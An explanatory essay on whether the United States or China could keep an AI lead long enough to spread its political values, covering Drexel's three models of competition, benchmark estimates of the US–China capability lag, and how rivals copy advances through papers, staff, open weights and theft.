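# Whether the United States or China could hold an AI lead long enough to spread its values worldwide

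## The argument and what it depends on

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and many American policymakers expect that whichever country leads will spread its political values along with its technology. A common reply is that rivals copy each other and leads last only months, so neither country stays far enough ahead for long enough. Whether this reply is right depends on two lengths of time. The lag is the number of months the follower takes to match a level of capability the leader has reached. The take-hold time is how long values need to become established abroad firmly enough to persist after the rival catches up.

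"Values" here means the political and moral norms that a state promotes, such as free expression for the United States or party authority for China. A company that builds an AI model has its own preferences, and the model may spread these to foreign users without spreading the government's norms.

### Basic concepts

The AI systems in this debate are mostly large language models, the type behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the outputs are good. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date, so a model can stop being one when better models appear, even if it hasn't changed. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the computing power they supply.

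Chips are physical goods, so governments can stop them at a border. The United States and its allies use export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and American policy has since loosened and then tightened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to Babic and Wong's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). In November 2026 his administration announced tighter limits on advanced AI chips, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported.

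Models spread more easily than chips. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and decides who gets access. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower puts many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower's model gains some of the leader's abilities this way, even though the follower never sees the leader's parameters. Export controls are meant to lengthen the follower's lag, while open weights and distillation tend to shorten it.

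### Drexel's claim

In June 2026, Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the clearest recent version of the reply. His *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel 2026) sorts American thinking on the subject into three models, which differ on how values spread from one country to another.

In the model of breakaway dominance, a country masters AI before anyone else, its lead makes it more powerful in general, and that power spreads its culture and politics, much as British law, language and institutions spread after Britain mastered the steam engine. On this view, values need no separate attention because their spread depends on who wins the technical contest, and the only policy that matters is to move faster than the rival.

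In the model of encoded values, a country's values spread through the technology itself. Designers build norms into tools and platforms, knowingly or not, and people who adopt the tools take on some of those norms. Drexel points to Chinese regulations that require frontier systems to "uphold core socialist values". A country competing in this way needs a vision of what its AI is for and the will to push the resulting products abroad. He thinks the United States has shown some of this will but very little vision. He also thinks American AI, through deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and the amplification of extreme content, may weaken American values more than it supports them.

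Emergent control regimes are the shared rules and institutions that rival powers build over time to govern a dangerous technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. The advantage goes to the power that drafts politically feasible rules and is credited with them. The closest existing example Drexel gives is the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

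The claim about closeness concerns only breakaway dominance. Drexel considers it unlikely that either country will "develop and maintain an AI lead significant enough" to extend its values globally, unchallenged, for any sustained time. First, breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough that its owner can defend. The main candidate is a takeoff, in which AI systems start to improve themselves faster than humans could, but he reports that even many bullish researchers increasingly doubt it. Second, the competition is tight, with Chinese laboratories tending to trail American ones by months, at a fraction of the cost. If the doubts about takeoff are wrong, this closeness matters much less, because a lead of months might then be enough.

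The words "globally" and "unchallenged" limit the claim a good deal. Drexel expects AI to carry plenty of influence abroad, much of it Chinese. He writes that "smart city" systems with built-in surveillance are already spreading across the Global South, and that cheap Chinese open models are gaining users in many countries. He fears a world full of inexpensive authoritarian AI that outsells slightly better American products. In that world, the country in second place would be spreading its values, and the shortness of any country's lead would not prevent it.

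The claim is nearly trivial if any competing supplier counts as a challenge, since neither country will then go unchallenged. The more interesting question is whether a lead could establish one country's values so widely that the rival's arrival would no longer dislodge them.

Others have reached similar conclusions about the race itself. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate contests between the two countries, including one to integrate AI into the economy and one to shape the global technology ecosystem, and argue that reaching the frontier first does not bring victory. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* puts it more bluntly in its subtitle, "Neither America Nor China Can Achieve True Tech Dominance".

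### The American assumption

The Trump administration committed itself to something close to breakaway dominance in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The introduction, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reprints with its researchers' comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes a "race to achieve global dominance" that matters because "[w]hoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". In the preamble, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's breakdown of the plan, Trump calls it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Drexel disputes almost every part of that phrase.

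Officials have described victory in similar terms. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". In statements quoted by Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

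These are statements about whose products and standards the world uses. Officials often leave the further step from standards to values unspoken, but they sometimes state it. The Action Plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values". Its diplomacy section, as copied in the policy database AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), instructs officials to press for international rules that "reflect American values". The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), issued the same day, requires the country to ensure that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator from Arizona whom Drexel quotes, took the step most openly. She warned that China would program AI with Chinese values, and she wanted to "make sure that American values are the values of the world".

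The administration's plan includes a programme that could help spread American values. It would export the whole technology stack (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, with the aim of turning the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance". A temporary lead could have lasting effects this way, which fits Drexel's model of encoded values about as well as it fits breakaway dominance. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the commentators in CNAS's edition, points out a weakness. Talk of dominance conflicts with the wish for allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers and about Washington using that dependence against them. This worry gives them a reason to keep a second supplier, which would make an early American advantage easier to undo.

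A 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, describes a more forceful route. In Transformer's summary of his "entente strategy", a coalition of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian states could then accept liberal democracy in exchange for AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military. The lead would give the coalition bargaining power, and users' habits would hardly matter. But the coalition would have to stay ahead until the bargain was struck and the political change was complete.

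### What Chinese leaders say they want

Chinese leaders also want their country to lead in AI. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping emphasised the importance of China achieving superiority in AI, according to the summary accompanying the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also urged improvement in domestic chips and software.

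China's public language on values, though, is quite different from America's. At the same session, Xi described AI as an international public good and called for a broadly accepted framework of global rules and standards as soon as possible, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which China released three days after the American plan, also describes AI as an international public good in its opening lines.

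Xi set out the position at more length on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for "a just and equitable system for global AI governance" and for open source and sharing (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarises him as saying that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures, and that governments should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept". The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) adds his view that countries should be free to develop systems suited to their own conditions, without having a single model forced on them. He offered 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. A text on the Renmin University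 of China website (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement founding a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in the same month.

In these documents, Beijing does not state the aim that Sinema did. That may be weak evidence of its intentions, since speeches to foreign audiences are diplomacy. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published an interpretation of the 2025 session that treated Xi's wish to "grasp the initiative" in governance as at least partly a competitive move. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from the specialists' forum DigiChina, described the 2026 conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of global AI development. China's domestic rule on socialist values also applies to Chinese frontier models, whatever their makers intend for foreign customers.

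China's stated position, that each government should fit AI to its own political conditions, is itself a value, and a world that adopted it would suit a ruling party that censors at home. If Beijing wants such a world, it arguably has an easier task than Washington, because the United States would need other countries to converge on norms such as free expression, while China would mostly need them not to. China might succeed without an AI lead. Its planning seems consistent with this, as far as one can tell. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) and concentrates on diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across industries.

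### Lag against take-hold time

Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, argue that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, whereas people who speak of a race usually have in mind a prize that only one side can have. Anyone can run the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on their own machines. If they are right, being first achieves little unless the leader makes use of the time before the follower catches up. The argument from closeness succeeds if the follower catches up before the leader's values take hold.

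Suppose, for illustration, that the follower is eight months behind. If the norms of the leader's AI take five years to stick in the foreign schools, firms and ministries that adopt it, the follower will have more than four years after catching up to offer them an alternative. If the norms take only six months to stick, the follower will catch up two months too late.

Take-hold begins when people abroad start using a system, so a leader that keeps its best model at home for a while uses up part of its lead. To catch up, the follower must match the capability in the laboratory and be able to supply foreign customers at a price and in a language that suits them. If AI models do not transmit national values to their users, and leadership does not spread them by some other route, the take-hold time is infinite and no lead is long enough. The conclusion would then be right, but for a reason unrelated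 to how close the competition is.

The argument can fail in four ways:

- The lag grows. Tighter export controls might, for example, starve Chinese developers of compute while American ones go on building.
- The take-hold time is short. The likeliest cause would be lock-in, a state in which changing supplier, standard or rule costs so much that an early choice persists.
- An unbroken series of short leads adds up to something that no single one of them could achieve.
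- One brief lead becomes decisive. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe this view, without adopting it, as the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, any gap can only widen, so that "even a small lead" becomes insurmountable. The follower would never catch up, and a lag of months before that point would say little about the lag after it.

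The possibility of an unbroken series is easy to overlook, because the word "lead" covers both a long lag and an unbroken lead. Take two imaginary histories of countries A and B:

- Long lag: A reaches a certain level in January 2027, and B reaches it in January 2032.
- Unbroken lead: A reaches a new level every six months, and B matches each one eight months after A.

In the unbroken-lead case, B is never more than eight months behind, but A is ahead on every date because it always makes its next advance before B has matched the last one. An observer could correctly report that leads last only months even if A had been first for a decade.

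Whether this makes the American assumption hold depends on what foreign users do each time B catches up with one of A's models. If they choose afresh with every generation, and a fair number switch, the take-hold time starts again and each short lead counts separately. If they stay with whichever supplier is best on the day, and that supplier is always A, their exposure to A's norms builds up over years, and the take-hold time should be compared with the length of the whole run. Other customers care little about having the best model and buy the cheapest one that does the job. An unbroken lead at the frontier may make no difference to them, and Drexel's warning about cheap Chinese AI assumes that there are many of them.

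## How large the American lead is and how it is measured

Evaluators estimate the American lead indirectly. They give models from both countries the same tests, called benchmarks, then take the best Chinese score and look up when an American model first did as well. A benchmark can consist of exam questions, programming jobs or a simulated computer network to break into. Published estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to nine months, mostly because evaluators use different tests and different rules for converting scores into months.

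### Epoch's index

The longest consistent record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a method from school testing. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and both are estimated from all the results together. Doing well on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than doing well on an easy one, and Epoch can compare models that haven't taken all the same tests. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

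Epoch measured the lag for each day since 2023 by taking the best Chinese model then available and counting back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ran from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Every frontier model in the period was American. The data stop around December 2025, so the average leaves out the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

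Newer scores make it possible to do the sum by hand. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3. The best American model at that date, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. There are two ways to turn the difference of 5.2 points into months:

- By trend: the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.17 points a month. Dividing 5.2 by 1.17 gives 4.4 months.
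- By neighbouring models: GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scores 156.2, slightly below Kimi K3. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scores 158.6, slightly above it. The American frontier passed Kimi K3's level somewhere between those dates, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

The two methods give similar results in this case. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the same range from preliminary scores.

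The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 on the index and no American model had beaten Fable 5, so the gap was still 5.2 points. But the lag, counted from 5 March, had grown to almost six months. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next big release, when it drops again. Articles written in the week of a Chinese release therefore tend to report the lag at its shortest.

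Epoch's score for Kimi K3 is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7, or about four months of progress at the current pace. Even if Fable 5's score were exact, the trend method would only narrow the lag to between two and seven months.

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Until reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) arrived in late 2024, the frontier rose by only six points a year. At that pace, a gap of 5.2 points would be a lag of ten months. Faster progress at the frontier shortens the lag in months even if the gap in ability stays the same.

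All of these figures are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Estimating how long today's lead will last requires a forecast of the forward-looking gap, the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The line reaches that level around 7 March 2027, 11 months after the release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forecast rests on the strong assumption that the Chinese trend continues unchanged, but it suggests that the usual backward-looking figures may understate how long the follower will take to catch up.

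### Why an eight-point gap became four months

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points between January and May 2026, which it reported as a lag of four months. At 14 points a year, a gain of eight points should take nearly seven months.

The main reason is the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recomputes them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of the recomputations. This standard is generous, because an open model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

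The remaining month arises partly because the frontier rises in steps and Epoch counts from the last day before the closed frontier passed the open model's score, which gives the shortest lag the data allow. The steps in the winter of 2025–26 were also steeper than the long-run average. On 28 May 2026, for example, the best open model in Epoch's table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The closed frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The lag was therefore a little over six months by the strict rule and 6.6 months by the trend.

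Epoch describes the eight points as similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An honest report could therefore put the same gap at four, six, seven or eight and a half months. The strict six-month figure is probably the fairest to compare with the American–Chinese figures, since Epoch's allowance for those was only one point.

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American models are closed, so the gap between Chinese and American models is closely related to the gap between open and closed ones. The two gaps used to differ more. Epoch's earlier study of open models found that they trailed the frontier by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Chinese models trailed by about seven months over the same period. Some of the best open models in the earlier years were American,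 such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was ahead of every Chinese model when it came out in July 2024.

### The US government's tests

The American government runs its own evaluations through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones, and in November it found the same of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In May 2026, it concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

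CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used the simplest form of item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated ability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting each domain equally, and put ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro makes its odds of success about 14 times as high, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should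 succeed about 93% of the time. Overall, the Chinese model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

By DeepSeek's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

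Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that users in a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called the evaluation "a hit piece" and complained about the choice of held-out tests. Their complaints have some merit, since outsiders cannot check a private test and CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also writes the export rules on chips, so it is not a neutral party. CAISI notes that it had to estimate DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

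These doubts have decent answers, though. The agency committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. A private abstract reasoning test from the non-governmental ARC Prize Foundation showed a similar gap, 79% against 46%, as did a public cyber test. The gap therefore seems to depend at least as much on whether a test involves hard reasoning or long practical tasks as on whether it is secret.

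Epoch uses a different set of tests from CAISI, but the two agree closely on how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models. The model scores 149.2 in Epoch's September data, and the first American model to score higher was GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. But Epoch gives a higher score, 151.0, to Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and trailed by only five months. CAISI's figure is the lag of one Chinese model, so the national lag at the time may have been shorter.

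The next measurement, in July, showed a shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same narrowing in cyber capabilities. It reported that recent open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

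Kimi K3, released a week later, was near the top of general rankings, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier at hacking. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. A single estimate of the lag in AI averages over differences this large between capabilities.

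### Gaps in percent

Some of the most widely quoted figures for the American lead are percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464.

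What a rating predicts is the share of votes. With a difference of D points, the higher-rated model should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the comparisons. For D = 39 this is 0.556, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, when 50% would mean a tie.

The 2.7% gap is 39 points divided by 1,464, but this percentage isn't meaningful because the zero of Arena's rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, without changing the models or the predicted votes.

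The 56% still suggests that, for the kinds of questions people bring to Arena, many users would hardly notice which country's model they had, which matters for winning users abroad. But voters judge single answers to their own questions, and few of them set a task that would take an expert a day. A near tie on Arena is therefore consistent with CAISI finding 14-fold odds in the same months.

The other prominent percentage comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. On 5 October 2026 its analyst Robert Lea put the gap at a record low of 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. He used LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

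This scale has a true zero and a maximum of 100. Near the maximum, the percentage gap between two models depends heavily on whether it is calculated from points scored or points missed. The Chinese model scored 3% lower than the leader but missed 14% more points (18.9 against 16.6). The gap in scores fell from 15% to 3%, which shows real progress on these questions, but part of the fall may come from the leader having little room left to improve. Lea cautioned that such rankings shift. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

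### October and November 2026

In late November 2026, less than two months after Bloomberg's record low, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that tighter limits on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The nine-month figure is a projection, and nobody seems to have measured a lag that long in November. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and the article argues that the gap could grow to nine months if the restrictions are effective. It also reports an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

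The article reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which put it 18 points behind. In August the gap was only three points, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 60 each, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Between the two readings, however, Artificial Analysis changed the index, and American companies released stronger models. Chinese models did worse on some of the added benchmarks, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The two gaps are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other, and the published totals do not show how much of the widening came from the new models and how much from the new tests.

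The older version of the index had the opposite problem and understated the American lead. scaling01 calculated in July that Kimi K3 was only about six weeks behind on it, compared with four to five months on the ECI. More than half of the index's weight went to agent tasks and short programming problems, on which Chinese developers have done particularly well.

Rankings are even less stable. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on this index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because several American companies had released better models.

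The October and November reports thus differ in their tests, the Chinese model they cover, and whether they describe the present or a possible future. They are equally weak evidence that the gap had nearly closed in October and that it tripled in two months. A CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation in September, puts China three to 12 months behind. That range is hard to dispute but too wide to be of much use for policy.

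### What the scores leave out

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can no longer separate them, so the gaps between them look smaller than they are. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on three mathematics tests, about the same as the American models, and it beat Mythos Preview on one of them. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that the American lead had gone, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% against 80% for Mythos Preview.

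Developers also tune their models to the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says this is standard practice across much of the industry and that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. American companies do it too, so tuning biases the comparison only if one side does it more or depends on it more. Some evidence suggests that the Chinese side does. Epoch observes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers put more effort into the public ones. Interconnects accepts Z.ai's published scores as genuine but thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models.

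A developer can also choose which test results to publish. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber skills, and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch ran FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

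Unreleased models also hide part of the lead. Public estimates of the lead are based on release dates, but companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or business reasons. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got a model of about the same estimated ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. Anthropic may therefore have had a capability for three and a half months that no public comparison could show, though it isn't certain that the February version was as good as the later one.

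Chinese companies also hold models back. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk. A fair measure would compare the best unreleased models on both sides, but nobody outside the companies can make that comparison. China's true lag is probably somewhat longer than public models suggest, if American companies have more unreleased progress than Chinese ones.

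How much unreleased models matter in measuring the lead depends on how the lead is supposed to spread values. A model that only its makers can use gives them no influence over users abroad, so the lag between the two countries' released models is the right measure of that influence. Unreleased models count if the lead is supposed to work through military strength or through AI systems that speed up AI research.

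### The record since 2024

The table shows, for Chinese models that set a new Chinese record on the ECI, how many months earlier an American model had first scored higher. Applying this one rule to one set of scores, those Epoch AI used in September 2026, removes some of the noise. Near ties are not treated as ties.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model above it | Lag in months |
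|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 (April 2025) | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 |
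| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4 |

These are the lags on the day of release, when they are shortest. The one-month lag for DeepSeek-R1 is below the four-month minimum that Epoch published from earlier scores. Single rows are not very reliable, because revising scores by a few points can change a lag by months.

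Since September 2024, every Chinese record has come between one and eight months after an American model passed the same level. The lag grew from January 2025 to March 2026 and then shrank until July, so the apparent trend depends on the period chosen. China appears to be falling behind in data that end in March 2026, and close to catching up in data that start then. Projections also differ depending on the index used. scaling01 projected from July's Artificial Analysis scores that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but the trend lines based on that month's ECI scores never crossed.

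All 18 models that set a record on Epoch's index between March 2023 and June 2026 came from American companies. American models also led the Arena and LiveBench comparisons and the Artificial Analysis scores of November. Chinese models have never led on a broad index, but they have led on particular skills. Kimi K3, for example, beat every other model at building attractive web pages.

*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people in Washington often still talk of China catching up or winning. Its author, Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, which studies AI policy, thinks people confuse the gap at the frontier with China's strengths in other areas, such as electricity supply or the spread of AI through industry. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be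 enough, none had a clear answer.

The record so far looks much like the imaginary case of country A, which stayed first for years although country B matched each of its advances within eight months. It contains no evidence that either country has opened a long lag, and little evidence that the lag is shrinking toward zero.

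## How rivals copy an advance

Chinese developers have matched American advances within months, partly because much of what American laboratories learn reaches them. Knowledge spreads through published papers, released models, the answers models give to customers, staff who change employers, and theft. Even knowing that a method works helps a rival. These channels carry different kinds of knowledge, and some are much harder to close than others.

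### Papers, people and stolen files

A published paper gives rivals the whole idea on the day it appears. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), cites this as an example of how "leaky" AI knowledge is. Rivals still need chips, data and the many small engineering choices that papers usually leave out. A company can also keep rivals from learning its ideas this way by not publishing, and the leading American companies now disclose little about how they train their best models.

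An open-weight release gives rivals a working model at once, but they can't tell from its weights how the developer produced it. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, Meta still reportedly needed teams of engineers to work out the techniques behind it, Arbel and Tokson write. DeepSeek had itself built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models. American companies now keep their best models closed, so open releases probably pass more from China to the United States than the other way. The flow from China may be shrinking too. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, said Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open releases, but according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published later that year, most of them still publish their best models.

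Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which training runs failed and which data helped, and their new employer can benefit from it immediately. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that this is hard to prevent, because confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law protect specific information but not general skill and insight. He adds that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. These researchers could take knowledge to China, but the figure does not show how many have. 80,000 Hours reports that a growing share of the top researchers who studied in China stay there to work. As a result, fewer will bring back what they learned in American laboratories, but Chinese companies may also need that knowledge less.

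Theft is potentially the fastest channel, because a thief who copies a closed model's parameters has the whole model. If the thief also has the chips to run it, the lag for that generation falls to zero. In March 2023, someone leaked Meta's first Llama model, and developers soon built a family of models on it. Abiri notes that an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal work the same year.

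Arbel and Tokson expect a true race to involve espionage. AI companies keep their models in networked data centres, which state hackers can enter more easily than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets. Better security is the main barrier to theft, but the pressure to move fast undermines it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much rivals have already taken, since a successful theft may go unnoticed.

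### From o1 to R1

The fact that an advance works is the hardest thing to hide from rivals, because a company reveals it by selling the product. The best-known case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering).

Before OpenAI released o1, researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they could spend more computation on each question. OpenAI said it had taught o1 to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. But OpenAI didn't publish its training recipe, and it showed users only a summary of o1's chain of reasoning. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but they had to find out for themselves which problems to train on, how to score the attempts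 and how to keep the training stable.

DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published a description of its method along with the weights. Its engineers started from V3, the company's existing language model. They gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it for getting them right. Long chains of reasoning developed without anyone showing the model how to write them. The engineers then added worked examples and further rounds of training to make the final version more readable and more widely useful. (The one-month lag for R1 in Epoch's record counts from the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024.)

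Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI sped up its rival's progress by releasing o1, which showed that the approach would scale. Competitors then redirected their work toward a target they knew they could reach. This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show how much o1 contributed. DeepSeek had already done part of the work by February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, when it published a paper describing the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1.

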